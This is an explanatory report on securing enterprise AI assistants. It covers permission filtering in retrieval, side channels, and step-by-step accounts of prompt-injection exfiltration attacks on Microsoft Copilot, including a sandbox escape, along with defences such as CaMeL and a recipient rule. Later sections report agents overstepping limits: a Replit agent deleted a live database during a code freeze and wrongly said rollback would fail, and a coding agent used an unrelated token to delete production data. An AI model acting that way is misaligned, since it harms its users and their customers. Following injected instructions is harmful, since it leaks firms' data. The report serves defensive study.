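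A second permission check after the graph step stopped every leak in Thornton's tests and added less than a millisecond. It also removed the shared names, because they belonged to no tenant, and this reduced the permitted material from 94 items per query to 56. A more precise check could keep the names and block only the restricted passages, but Thornton did not test one.

### Rules inside the database

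When an application adds the permission filter, a programmer can forget to include it. With row-level security, the database attaches a permission rule to a table and applies it to every query.

Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, compared two designs using 50,000 documents and 20 tenants. The first searched the documents and then filtered the results in application code. With simulated bugs in that filter, it leaked another tenant's data in two of 1,000 queries. The second combined the search and the filter in a single database query and leaked nothing. It was also faster, typically taking 0.46 milliseconds for a search limited by tenant and category, compared with 1.77 milliseconds for the first design.

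Liu and colleagues cite this as evidence for row-level security, but it is stronger evidence for filtering as part of the search than for any particular database feature. The 0.2% depends on how often the simulated bugs occurred, so it does not estimate how often real systems leak. Both designs ran in PostgreSQL, a general-purpose database, not a specialised vector database. The query that Budigi and Sirigiri print also limits results with an ordinary condition, which a programmer could leave out.

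Row-level security can also leak information without returning a forbidden row. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (Espiritu and Cash, 2026) explains that databases often run a user's query on all the rows and then remove the hidden ones, because this is faster. A query that matches a hidden row takes slightly longer, even though the user sees no result. On a PostgreSQL database with a million patient rows, Espiritu and Cash could detect such matches with more than 99.9% accuracy under one common type of permission rule. Even on a heavily loaded server, they needed to repeat each measurement only a few times. They could reconstruct whole hidden records by combining many queries.

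They also recovered words from hidden documents in Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, two widely used text search systems. Those systems rank results using statistics from the whole collection, so hidden documents affect the scores that users see.

PostgreSQL can apply the permission rule first, but it then often has to scan the whole table for each query. An employee using a chat box usually cannot write precise database queries or time them, so the attack is a greater concern when analysts have direct access. It could also matter when an agent writes its own queries.

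### Checking the source system live

The assistant can also look up permissions when somebody asks a question. *RAG Authorization* describes two ways to do this with OpenFGA, an open-source permission service. The software can check each document that the search finds, or it can request a list of every document the user may read and keep only the results on that list. Both methods remove results after the search, so the buyer is left with three passages. A developer could instead pass the list to the search as a filter, and the buyer would get ten, but this would be slow for an employee who can open a million files.

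If the permission service is unavailable, the assistant has to either refuse the question or answer it without checking permissions. The check is also only as current as the service's records. If the firm copies permissions from SharePoint into the service overnight, an employee who loses access to a file in the morning could keep using it through the assistant all day.

The designs work well together. The system in the running example of *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* filters before and after the search and keeps the most restricted material in a separate section. A live permission check would suit the second filter, because it would have to look up only ten passages and would catch any whose permissions had just changed.

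### How the checks go wrong

Permissions copied into an index can become out of date. If the index stores 300 passages from one document, it holds 300 copies of that document's permissions, and the firm has to update all of them when the permissions change. Storing the names of groups instead of individuals helps when staff move, because only the group's membership changes, but the firm still has to update every copy when somebody restricts the document itself.

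Labels can also be wrong from the start. Thornton found no leaks with 5 to 10% of labels wrong once the second check was in place, although Liu and colleagues cite Thornton as showing that graph-based search remains vulnerable at those rates. The tests changed up to 5% of sensitivity labels at random and, separately, forged tenant labels on planted documents at rates of up to 10%. The existing documents kept their correct tenant labels, which provided most of the protection. The tests therefore provide little evidence about what happens when a real document is filed under the wrong tenant.

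Missing labels caused leaks in an experiment by Liu and colleagues, who removed 12.5% of the labels and let the software treat unlabelled documents as open to everyone. The models then copied protected text word for word in 9.4 to 12.5% of cases. Treating unlabelled documents as closed would have prevented this, though employees would lose access to some harmless files until somebody labelled them.

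The user's identity can get lost between services. An employee signs in to a chat program, which calls a search service, which queries a database. If the search service uses its own account and does not pass on the employee's identity, the database can apply only the service's permissions. Security researchers call such a service a confused deputy, because it has wide access but acts for somebody with less. Row-level security does not always prevent this problem. In one type of rule that Espiritu and Cash tested, the database reads the user's site from a session setting. If an application fills in the wrong site, the database will enforce the wrong person's permissions. In a shared channel, the software also has to check the permissions of everyone who will see the answer, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience*.

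Caches can serve one person's answer to another. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) describes tagging cached entries by tenant to keep customers' data apart. Tenant tags would not separate a buyer from a lawyer at the same firm, so an internal cache also needs to record which permissions each answer depended on. OpenAI had a related failure in March 2023, when it took ChatGPT offline because a bug in caching software had shown some users the titles of other people's chats.

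When tenants share an index, keeping their documents separate depends on every search applying the right filter. Budigi and Sirigiri describe a live RAG system, at a company they do not name, that leaked one tenant's documents to another. Shared search systems can also leak information in subtler ways. Espiritu and Cash report that Wang, Grubbs and colleagues showed that ranking scores in such systems, including GitHub's, could reveal whether a chosen word appeared in private material. Espiritu and Cash found no evidence that GitHub changed its system in response.

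### Can a model decide who may see what?

Rules need accurate labels, which many firms lack. Some researchers have therefore tried using a language model to judge whether a request fits the user's role.

In *ARBITER*, Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues (2025) tested a system in which a model checked the question against the user's role before the search, then checked the answer before the user saw it. The documents were 603 spell descriptions from the game Dungeons & Dragons, where each spell belongs to certain types of character. A wizard could ask about Fireball, for example, but not about a healing spell reserved for clerics. The test had 389 questions, of which the system should block 261 and allow 128.

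The best model decided correctly 85% of the time, compared with 91% for a static filter that matched roles to labels. Their F1 scores, which combine missed and mistaken blocks, were 0.89 and 0.93. Judging by the published figures, the model let through about 9% of forbidden questions and the static filter about 2%. Both blocked roughly a quarter of permitted questions.

The comparison probably understates the advantage of rules. In some of the static filter's failures, the answering model already knew the game and described a spell without the document. It could not do this with a confidential contract unless the contract had been in its training data. Some permitted documents that the search had failed to find were also counted against the filter.

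Byun, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Multifaceted-RAG for Enterprise*, built a filter for a Korean carmaker's engineering data. It decides whether a question is safe to send to an outside model, not whether an employee may read a document. The filter caught 99.01% of sensitive questions when they included project names, but 74.35% on a test set that also included questions without project names.

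Liu and colleagues report 74.35% as the result for questions that omit project names, but the figure covers questions with and without names. The filter caught about 42 of the 90 questions without names, or 47%. These questions are hard for people to catch too, and an expert caught only 76.44% of the sensitive questions in the combined set. For example, an engineer who asks why a bracket has to move may reveal a design weakness without using any word that looks confidential.

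*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) tested models that turn questions into database queries and found that the models with fewer leaks tended to refuse too many legitimate requests. Model-based filters may be useful as a second layer, especially for unlabelled documents, but they are a poor replacement for access rules when the firm already knows who may read a file.

### Restricted conclusions from permitted documents

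An assistant can reveal restricted information even if the user is allowed to read every passage it retrieves. Suppose a firm lets managers see a team's average salary but not individual salaries. The average is £50,000 for five people and £52,000 after a sixth joins. If nobody else's pay has changed, an assistant that retrieves both averages can work out that the new employee earns (6 × £52,000) − (5 × £50,000) = £62,000.

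People could always infer restricted information by combining documents they were allowed to read, but an assistant can find and combine the pieces much faster. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes this as a function f(d₁, d₂, …, dⱼ) → r, where a user may read each document d but perhaps not the result r. With a language model, nobody has a precise description of f, so nobody can list every possible result in advance. The paper calls the general problem unsolved and cites an attack that split forbidden requests into harmless-looking tasks and succeeded in 71% of attempts across 14 business scenarios.

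A firm can still protect conclusions that it identifies in advance. For salaries, it could publish averages only once a year, or refuse to give a new average when only one person has joined or left since the last one. The second rule requires a record of earlier answers, which is another derived copy to protect. It also fails if two managers each ask for one average and share the results.

Limits on quotation leave a similar gap. Some systems let users get answers from a document but not copy its text. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that removed phrases matching the source, and it cut long word-for-word copying to zero. An attacker who adapted each question to the previous reply still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from one model after three questions, up from 3.3% after one. A test with a single question would therefore have made the filter look much safer than it was.

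### Testing whether a document is in the store

Sometimes the mere fact that an organisation holds a document is secret. A person's record in a clinic's files could reveal that they are a patient there, and a firm's draft contract could reveal a negotiation. In a membership test, an attacker who already has a copy of a document tries to find out whether it is in the document store. *E-MIA* (2026) distinguishes this from the older problem of testing whether a document was in a model's training data.

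Nguyen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Five Queries Are Enough*, tested whether a document was in the store by asking ordinary-looking questions about it and checking whether the answers contained facts that followed from it. With five questions per document, their method reached an AUC of up to 0.991. AUC measures how often the test ranks a document in the store above one that is not, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect test 1. An earlier method scored 0.915 and needed about 30 questions. Both figures come from public collections of scientific and medical text, not private company files.

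If the attacker has no permission to use the document, filtering before the search should stop this test, because the document cannot affect the answer. Filtering does not help when an assistant draws on documents that its users cannot open themselves, as many customer support assistants do.

Nguyen and colleagues tried several defences, including rewriting questions, re-sorting results and adding random noise, but these did not stop the attack. With one model, Phi-4, the AUC stayed at around 0.90 whichever defence they used. The attack questions were also hard to detect. GPT-4 recognised only about 6% of them, while a detector based on similarity to stored documents caught more but wrongly flagged up to 88% of normal questions. A limit on the number of questions would have to be very strict, because an attacker needs only five.

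Liu and colleagues cite a more promising result from Abouelenein and Torki, who built the document store with differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one record can affect a result. This protection reduced the accuracy of a membership test from 70.22% to 53.60%, while accuracy on the system's normal task fell by 2.6%. The test was much weaker than the newer five-question method, so the protection might not hold against that attack.

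## How can an outsider's message make an assistant leak data?

Permission checks decide which documents an assistant may read on an employee's behalf, but an outsider may have written some of those documents. Suppose a supplier emails the buyer from the earlier example. The assistant may later find that email while answering a question and put it in the context window next to the firm's price comparisons. If the email contains instructions and the model follows them, the supplier can get information out of the firm without an account or a password.

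This is prompt injection, a term the software developer Simon Willison coined. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, distinguishes it from jailbreaking, where a user tricks a model into producing something embarrassing or forbidden. He writes that developers who confuse the two often ignore prompt injection because they think a chatbot's embarrassing answers are the vendor's problem. But if a firm's assistant reads staff email, prompt injection can leak that email, which could harm the firm much more than an embarrassing answer.

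The supplier's email turns the assistant into a confused deputy. Every permission check still passes because the assistant searches under the buyer's identity and fetches only what the buyer may open. Nothing in the request shows that the supplier chose what to search for.

### Willison's three conditions

A leak of this kind needs an assistant with access to private data. The assistant must also read untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have written. Finally, it needs an outbound channel, some way for data to leave. Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta. Removing any one of the conditions stops the leak:

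- **No private data.** The attacker can still give instructions, but the assistant has nothing worth stealing. A chatbot that answers only from a published product catalogue is an example.
- **No untrusted content.** The outsider has no way to give instructions. A staff handbook assistant meets this test if only the personnel department can edit the handbook.
- **No outbound channel.** The model may follow the instructions and even write a secret into its answer, but only the employee sees it.

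This test covers only data theft. An assistant without an outbound channel can still repeat false advice that a supplier planted, or change records if it has the tools.

Besides email, untrusted content includes customers' comments on support tickets and suppliers' contracts, even contracts that an employee has saved in SharePoint. Willison's examples of outbound channels include loading an image, sending a request to another program and giving the user a link to click.

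One connector can meet all three conditions. GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, offers a connector based on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving tools to models. Researchers showed that the connector could read public issues, which an attacker could have filed, then read private code and publish that code in a proposed change. Willison thinks MCP encourages people to combine tools from different makers, who cannot protect users from the risks of combining them.

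An office assistant needs private data to be useful, and it usually has to read what outsiders send. Vendors therefore tend to work on blocking the third condition, a way to send data out. Willison lists 14 cases of this kind of leak between April 2023 and February 2025, in products from companies including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Slack. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the outbound channel, which Microsoft has had to do repeatedly.

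### Eighteen months of Copilot leaks

Between June 2025 and December 2026, researchers disclosed three sets of flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot and one in Copilot Personal, the consumer product. The scores in the table use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which goes up to 10.

| Detail | EchoLeak | SearchLeak | CoSnitch | ReLeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | June 2025 | June 2026 | August 2026 | December 2026 |
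| Product | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Microsoft 365 Copilot's enterprise search | Copilot Personal | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
| Entry point | Email | Link to a Microsoft address | Link to a Microsoft address | Email |
| Data in reach | Anything in the context window | Mail, calendar and files the user may open | Copilot chats, plus Gmail, Google Drive and Calendar if connected | Data that Copilot can reach with the user's permissions |
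| Outbound channel | Image loaded through Microsoft Teams | Image loaded through Bing | Request to the attacker's server | Image loaded through Bing; link in a generated file; program run by Copilot |
| User action | Asking an ordinary question | One click | One click | Asking an ordinary question |
| Severity score | 9.3 | 6.5 from Microsoft, 7.5 from NVD | 8.8 | 8.6 for the program flaw; none public for the others |
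| Fixed | By 11 June 2025 | By June 2026 | 18 August 2026 | 17 September, 11 November and 15 November 2026 |
| Known real use | None | None | None | None |

Aim Labs, the research team of a company called Aim Security, found EchoLeak. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes several versions, the most serious of which had these stages:

1. The attacker emails an employee. Microsoft's classifiers for injected prompts let the email through because it reads like instructions to a person.

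2. The employee asks Copilot an ordinary work question. The email covers many common office topics, so the search is likely to return it alongside the firm's own documents.

3. The model follows the email's instructions, picks out sensitive information from the context window and writes it into the address of an image.

4. Microsoft's filter for outside links misses the address, because it does not cover every accepted way of writing one.

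5. The employee's browser loads the image automatically. Copilot's web page accepts images only from approved sites, but one of these is a Teams service that will fetch content from any other address. It passes the data to the attacker's server.

Ravia calls this a zero-click attack because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything, though they did have to use Copilot. The email could also stop Copilot from citing it, so anyone who checked the sources would have found nothing odd. According to Ravia, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack.

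Ravia proposes the term "LLM scope violation" for cases where an outsider's text makes a model use privileged data. Willison (2025) saw no need for a new term. His post on the report, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes EchoLeak as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products. He is right that the underlying cause was the same, but Ravia says earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious source or tightly restricted what an attacker could take. EchoLeak had neither limit, which makes it a more serious threat to a firm.

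A year later, the security firm Varonis used a link to extract data from Copilot's enterprise search. Taler (2026) explains in *SearchLeak* that the link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so ordinary phishing filters did not block it. The link carried text for the search box, which Copilot treated as instructions as soon as the page opened. Copilot then searched the employee's mailbox and began an answer that included an image address containing the stolen data.

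Microsoft had a safeguard that turned such images into harmless text, but it ran only after Copilot had finished the answer. By then the browser, which displayed the answer piece by piece, had already requested the image. That request went to Bing, an approved site, whose image search then fetched the attacker's address. In the demonstration, Varonis took only an email's subject line, but subject lines often include one-time security codes.

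In SearchLeak, the outsider's text reached the assistant as if the employee had typed it. A system that treats emails and documents as untrusted but search-box input as trusted would have accepted it. Varonis had earlier used the same technique on consumer Copilot, in an attack it named Reprompt, and was surprised that it also worked on the enterprise product.

Microsoft's advisory on SearchLeak, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), is dated 4 June. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft's and NVD's scores differ because Microsoft took the need for a click into account, while NVD assumed that the user did not have to do anything. Microsoft's assumption fits the attack Varonis described. Even so, Microsoft rated the flaw critical on its separate severity scale. NopalCyber, a security company, reported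 no use of SearchLeak outside Varonis' demonstration.

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a chain of flaws in the consumer version of Copilot, which researchers found by talking to Copilot. When Copilot refused a request, it explained why, and these explanations helped the researchers make a link that ran their instructions as soon as the page opened. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, another flaw in the chain let a web page plant instructions in Copilot's long-term memory when the user asked for a summary. Changing the password did not remove the instructions.

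Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft took about eight months to fix it. Breached.Company (2026) notes that the flaw did not affect enterprise versions of Copilot. A firm's data could still have been exposed if an employee had connected a work Google account to a personal Copilot.

On 3 December 2026 the EchoLeak team, by then part of Cato Networks, disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, presents them as a follow-up to EchoLeak. Once again an unread email supplied the instructions, and Copilot read it while answering an employee's ordinary question. The attacks differed in how the data left:

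- **Images.** The employee's browser loaded an image, and Bing passed the data in its address to an outside server.
- **Generated files.** Copilot saved an Office document or PDF with the data in a link, and Microsoft's background processing followed the link. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, a Russian news article, reports that this happened one to eight minutes after the chat ended, even if nobody opened the file.
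- **Programs.** Copilot can run code in a sandbox, a closed environment that Microsoft's documentation says has no network traffic. The researchers got around the restriction and sent data straight out.

SearchLeak had already used Bing in the same way. That attack needed three flaws in a row, so Microsoft could have stopped it by fixing any one of them, without changing how Bing behaved. Taler does not say which one Microsoft fixed.

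The other two channels depended on things Copilot could do besides answering in text. Faisal (2026) points out in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* that every new ability gives data another possible way out. A firm that reviewed Copilot's outbound channels in 2025 would therefore need to repeat the review whenever Microsoft adds a feature.

Cato reported the ReLeak flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Going by the dates of the fixes, Microsoft took between four and 16 weeks to fix each one. Microsoft made the changes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install and could not apply the fixes sooner themselves. Antipov adds that Cato used AI agents to write tests, study Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. Attackers could presumably do the same.

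The evidence that nobody used these attacks is stronger for EchoLeak than for ReLeak. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected by EchoLeak, and Microsoft could search its own records for signs of the attack. Cato says only that it knows of no ReLeak victims. A customer would struggle to check this for itself. In the image attacks, its network records might show nothing more unusual than a browser loading a picture from a Microsoft site.

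### A meeting date that reveals a revenue figure

Employees had no chance to stop these leaks, because the data left automatically. It seems safer for a person to check the assistant's draft emails before sending them, but *Position* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Microsoft, gives an example in which this check fails.

Bob, who has no access to Alice's files, emails her to suggest a meeting. He hides an instruction in the email for her assistant to look up a confidential project's revenue and propose a date that matches it. Alice asks the assistant to draft a reply. The assistant finds the revenue, $7 million, in a message and suggests meeting on 7 May. Alice sees a polite reply with a plausible date and sends it, and Bob learns the revenue from the date.

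Alice would not catch the leak by reading the draft more carefully, because the date looks like any other. The day of the month can stand for any whole number up to 31, which is not much information but can be enough. If the reply also proposed one of 16 half-hour slots in the working day, it could distinguish 31 × 16 = 496 values, and Bob could write again to get more information.

The same thing can happen in a shared document. Bob hides instructions in a report that he and Alice are writing together. When Alice asks the assistant to improve the text, it may draw on files that only she can open, and Bob can read the result.

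The example shows that review can fail, but Bhatt and colleagues give no success rate for the attack. The model might ignore the hidden text, or choose 7 May because Alice is free that day, and Bob could not easily tell whether the hidden text had influenced the choice.

It also shows why the wording of a request is a poor guide to its safety. Alice's manager could have a good reason to email her asking for the same revenue figure. The two requests differ in who will receive the answer, so Bhatt and colleagues base their remedy on the recipient.

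### The recipient rule

Under their rule, the assistant may put a document into the context window only if everybody involved in the exchange is allowed to read it. If R is the set of people involved, including the user, and A(d) is the set of people allowed to read document d, the condition is:

R ⊆ A(d)

So everyone in R must also be in A(d). If Alice replies to Bob and copies in Charlie, all three need permission to read each document the assistant uses. For a shared report, the check covers everyone who can open it.

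When a document fails the check, the assistant can ask Alice whether to use it. If the assistant sends emails without her review, it has to leave the document out. In the example, Bob is not allowed to see the revenue figure, so the model doesn't receive it unless Alice agrees. Without the figure, the model cannot hide it in a date, and nobody has to work out whether Bob's email was an attack.

### How the remedies compare

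Input detectors check text for injected instructions before it reaches the model. A related method labels each piece of text with its source, so the model can treat outside text as less trustworthy. These methods make attacks harder, but EchoLeak and ReLeak both got past Microsoft's detectors.

Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security. An attacker can keep trying. If a detector had a 95% chance of stopping each of 20 different emails, and the results were independent, the chance of at least one getting through would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, because a detector that misses one email may miss similar ones. An attacker who learns from each failure could have a better than 64% chance.

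In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking, adapting their methods to each one. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the originally reported attack success rates were close to zero for most of the 12.

Output filters check the model's text for sensitive content. They can catch a salary or a password written out plainly, but not a revenue figure disguised as a date. They also need information about who will read the output, because a figure that is harmless in a note to Alice's manager may be secret from Bob. The quotation filter in Liu and colleagues' tests had a similar weakness.

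CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, separates control from data. One model reads only the user's request and writes a fixed plan. Another model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts the values the plan needs, such as a name or a date. If the buyer asks for a summary of a supplier's email, the plan is to open the email, summarise it and show the result. Instructions in the email to search for other suppliers' prices do not add a search to the plan, because the model that writes the plan never reads the email.

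Debenedetti and colleagues reported that a system using the CaMeL defence completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and personal tasks, with a guarantee against certain attacks. An unprotected system completed 84%. The loss is modest for a much stronger defence, though simulated tasks may be simpler than a real employee's work.

According to Bhatt and colleagues, the attack on Alice would still get past CaMeL. Drafting a reply may legitimately involve searching her mail for whatever Bob asked about, so the search could already be in the plan. They add that disguised information can evade CaMeL's security policies, though this depends on the policy. A policy that looks for revenue figures in the draft would miss the date, but CaMeL can also record where each value came from and who may read it. Much like the recipient rule, a policy based on those records could block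 any reply to Bob that drew on the revenue message, whatever the reply said.

Closing outbound channels stops data from leaving, even though the model can still be manipulated. For an in-house assistant, this could mean showing answers as plain text and running code on a machine with no network connection. Finding every channel is the hard part. Taler recommends checking the list of approved sites for any that will fetch an address supplied by a user, since those sites can pass data on.

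The table applies each remedy to three of the attacks.

| Remedy | EchoLeak: image address | SearchLeak: instructions in a link | Alice and Bob: coded date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input detector | Could catch it, but Microsoft's did not | Could catch it, but the text looks like the user's own | Could catch it |
| Output filter | Could catch it if the data is recognisable | Could catch it if the check runs before the browser loads the image | Very unlikely to catch it |
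| CaMeL | Needs a policy on what an answer may load | Needs the same policy, because the attacker's text may shape the plan | Needs a policy that tracks sources and readers |
| Closed outbound channels | Stops it | Stops it | Does not stop it, because Alice sends the reply |
| Recipient rule | Does not stop it if only the employee counts | Does not stop it if only the employee counts | Stops it unless Alice approves the document |

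The recipient rule misses some leaks because it counts only the intended readers of an answer. In EchoLeak, the only intended reader was the employee who asked the question, but the attacker received the data through an image that nobody meant to send. A stricter rule could also count the author of every email in the context window as a recipient. That would have blocked EchoLeak, but it would also stop the assistant from comparing a supplier's offer with the firm's internal prices, which a buyer would want it to do. Closing outbound channels would stop that kind of leak with less loss of usefulness.

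### Are fixed rules enough?

Bhatt and colleagues argue that only deterministic rules, which give the same result every time, can reliably prevent leaks. They have a good case against relying on detectors alone, because an attacker can easily send many emails and one success may be enough.

However, the Copilot attacks also got past deterministic controls. EchoLeak defeated a link filter and a list of approved image sites, SearchLeak defeated a step that neutralised images, and ReLeak defeated a sandbox that was supposed to have no network access. Even a strict rule can have gaps once it is built into a large product, and these controls failed because they missed a case, ran too late or had a flaw.

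The recipient rule also depends on accurate permissions. If an overshared file is open to the whole company, the rule lets an assistant use it in a reply to any colleague. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that access lists can be wrong and can change. The assistant also needs the list of recipients before it writes anything. If Alice adds someone to the email after the assistant has drafted it, the software must check the sources again and perhaps write a new draft.

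A strict check restricts the assistant most in replies to outsiders. A supplier normally has no access to the firm's files, so when the buyer answers a supplier, the assistant can use little more than their correspondence and anything the firm has published. The check could even exclude the firm's copy of the contract that the supplier signed, because the access list records only who may open that copy, even though the supplier already knows what it says.

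Bhatt and colleagues do not measure how much this loss of context would harm the replies. Microsoft has built their approach into a fine-tuning product, but that does not show how well the rule would work in an email assistant.

Asking the user for consent restores the context but adds work. A buyer who answers 30 suppliers a day and uses three internal documents for each reply would face 90 requests a day. Many people would probably start approving them without reading them. Approval steps were already a common weak point in PromptArmor's review.

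Still, Alice can learn something from a request to use a document that she cannot learn from the draft. She has no reason to question the date 7 May, but she could reasonably ask why a reply about a meeting needs Project X's revenue. The request must name the document and the recipient, because a general question about whether the assistant may use company data would not help her.

A firm could reduce these requests by keeping a folder for each supplier, containing only documents that staff are free to share with that company. The assistant could use the folder without asking, and the buyer could add other documents by hand when a reply needs them. The folders take some effort to maintain, but most routine replies would then need no approval. For emails that the assistant sends by itself, the firm should apply the rule without exceptions, because nobody will be there to notice a strange choice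 of source.

When only the employee reads the assistant's answers, the outbound channels matter more. A firm that builds its own assistant can close them, but Copilot's customers mostly have to wait for Microsoft to do so. In the meantime, they can use the site restrictions and labels described earlier to keep their most sensitive files away from Copilot, so that an attacker who found another flaw would have less to take.

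## What can go wrong when the model can change data or use credentials?

An assistant that can only read can leak a supplier's prices. If the firm also lets it edit orders and approve invoices, an attacker could plant an email that gets it to change the supplier's bank details, or it could delete the contract through a simple misunderstanding. How far the damage spreads depends largely on the identity the assistant acts under.

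### Whose permissions does the agent use?

Suppose the purchasing department wants an agent to read suppliers' emails and update the delivery dates on 12 open orders.

The easiest choice is to let the agent act as the buyer. It can then do anything the buyer can, including deleting orders and approving invoices, but it can't access other departments' records. The database log records every change under the buyer's name, so an investigator may not be able to tell the agent's actions from the buyer's unless the software marks them.

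A service account can have narrower permissions than the buyer or much wider ones. An account that can only change delivery dates is fairly safe. But one agent often serves a whole department, and its account then needs permission to do everything any user might request. If it serves 40 buyers, a mistake on one buyer's request can damage the other 39 buyers' orders.

The firm can also issue permission for this task alone, covering the delivery dates of these 12 orders for the next 15 minutes. Someone other than the model has to work out what access each task needs, because an email that hijacks the model could also lead it to request more access. Task permissions therefore suit routine jobs better than open-ended requests such as "sort out the late deliveries".

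| Identity | What a mistake could damage | What a hijacked agent could reach | What a thief gets from the credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's own permissions | Any record the buyer can change | The buyer's mail, files and approvals | The buyer's access, until the session ends or somebody revokes it |
| Shared service account | Records of everyone the agent serves | The same records, through one planted email | Often months of access to all of them |
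| Permission for one task | Delivery dates on 12 orders | Delivery dates on 12 orders | Almost nothing after 15 minutes |

### Stored credentials and the Salesloft Drift theft

An agent often proves its identity to other systems with a token, a string of characters that usually works for whoever presents it. Employees may have to confirm a sign-in on their phone, but software that runs unattended cannot do that, so it presents a stored token instead. A thief who copies the token can usually use it to get the same access as the agent.

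Many connectors use OAuth, a standard that lets people give an app limited access to an account without sharing their password. The app typically receives an access token, which soon expires, and a refresh token, which it uses to get new access tokens. A vendor whose connector serves hundreds of firms may therefore store tokens for all of them. An intruder who steals those tokens can use them to access the firms' accounts without tricking a model or breaking into any firm's network.

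Many firms had connected Drift, a chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft, to their customer records in Salesforce. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an intruder used stolen Drift tokens to enter customers' Salesforce systems from 8 August until at least 18 August 2025. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

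The intruder exported large amounts of data. The queries Google published covered accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases. The intruder then searched the data for Amazon cloud keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Google concluded that these credentials were the main target. A customer may paste a password into a support case to get help with a fault, so one stolen token can expose many more credentials.

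Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the first known access, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app store. According to the security firm Field Effect, Salesforce then disabled every integration with Salesloft's products. Salesloft had first indicated that customers without a Salesforce connection were unaffected, but on 28 August Google reported that the intruder had also used Drift Email tokens to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised.

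Revoking the tokens kept the intruder out but did not recover the data, so customers still had to search their Salesforce records for exposed passwords and keys and replace them. The intruder had deleted its query jobs, but the logs survived, so customers could check them for signs of what it had taken. Google's report does not describe anyone tricking the chat model, so a model that resisted every planted instruction would not have prevented the theft.

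### Deleted databases

Agents have also done serious damage without any attacker. Replit sells an agent that builds software from a user's descriptions. Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software businesses, was using it in July 2025 when it deleted a live company database with thousands of entries, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. According to AI Incident Database's *Replit*, this happened during a code freeze, after Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that an agent working in development had been able to delete production data, which the live system uses.

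The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. The Stack points out that Replit's guide described a rollback that covered database changes. The incident database's summary mentions significant data loss, but LatestLY reproduces a post in which Lemkin wrote that the rollback did work. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit responded by automatically separating development and production databases, improving its rollback system and developing a planning-only mode.

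A case from April 2026 is better documented, because both the customer and the hosting company published detailed accounts. PocketOS makes booking software, mainly for car rental firms. Its founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes how a coding agent deleted the company's production database in nine seconds. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in the coding tool Cursor. It went wrong in stages:

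1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it found that some credentials did not match.

2. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task.

3. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to everything in the company's account at Railway, the hosting company.

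4. The volume held production data. Railway carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation, and the volume's backups seemed to disappear too.

The agent was instructed not to run destructive git commands unless the user requested them, but the software did not enforce this rule. Git manages versions of code, so the rule did not literally cover deleting a database, though a careful employee would probably have understood its purpose.

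The agent's later explanation, which Crane treats as a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can write a plausible explanation that does not match how it produced its actions. Replit's agent was wrong about whether the rollback worked, which is much easier to check.

Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations or environments. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab replies that the company already offered tokens for a single workspace or project, and that a project token could be limited to one environment. He concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. A project token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion. But none of the token types he lists is limited to managing domains, which was all Crane wanted the token in this incident to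 do.

PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup, and its customers spent Saturday reconstructing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway also kept disaster backups at another site. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes Crane's message of 27 April that Railway had recovered the data. Railway's dashboard had already given users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API had not. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that deletions made through the API could also be undone for 48 hours.

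Antipov reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and that only some of the data could be recovered from backups. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused harm with no attacker involved. These cases alone don't show how often agents fail, which would also require a count of the tasks that went well.

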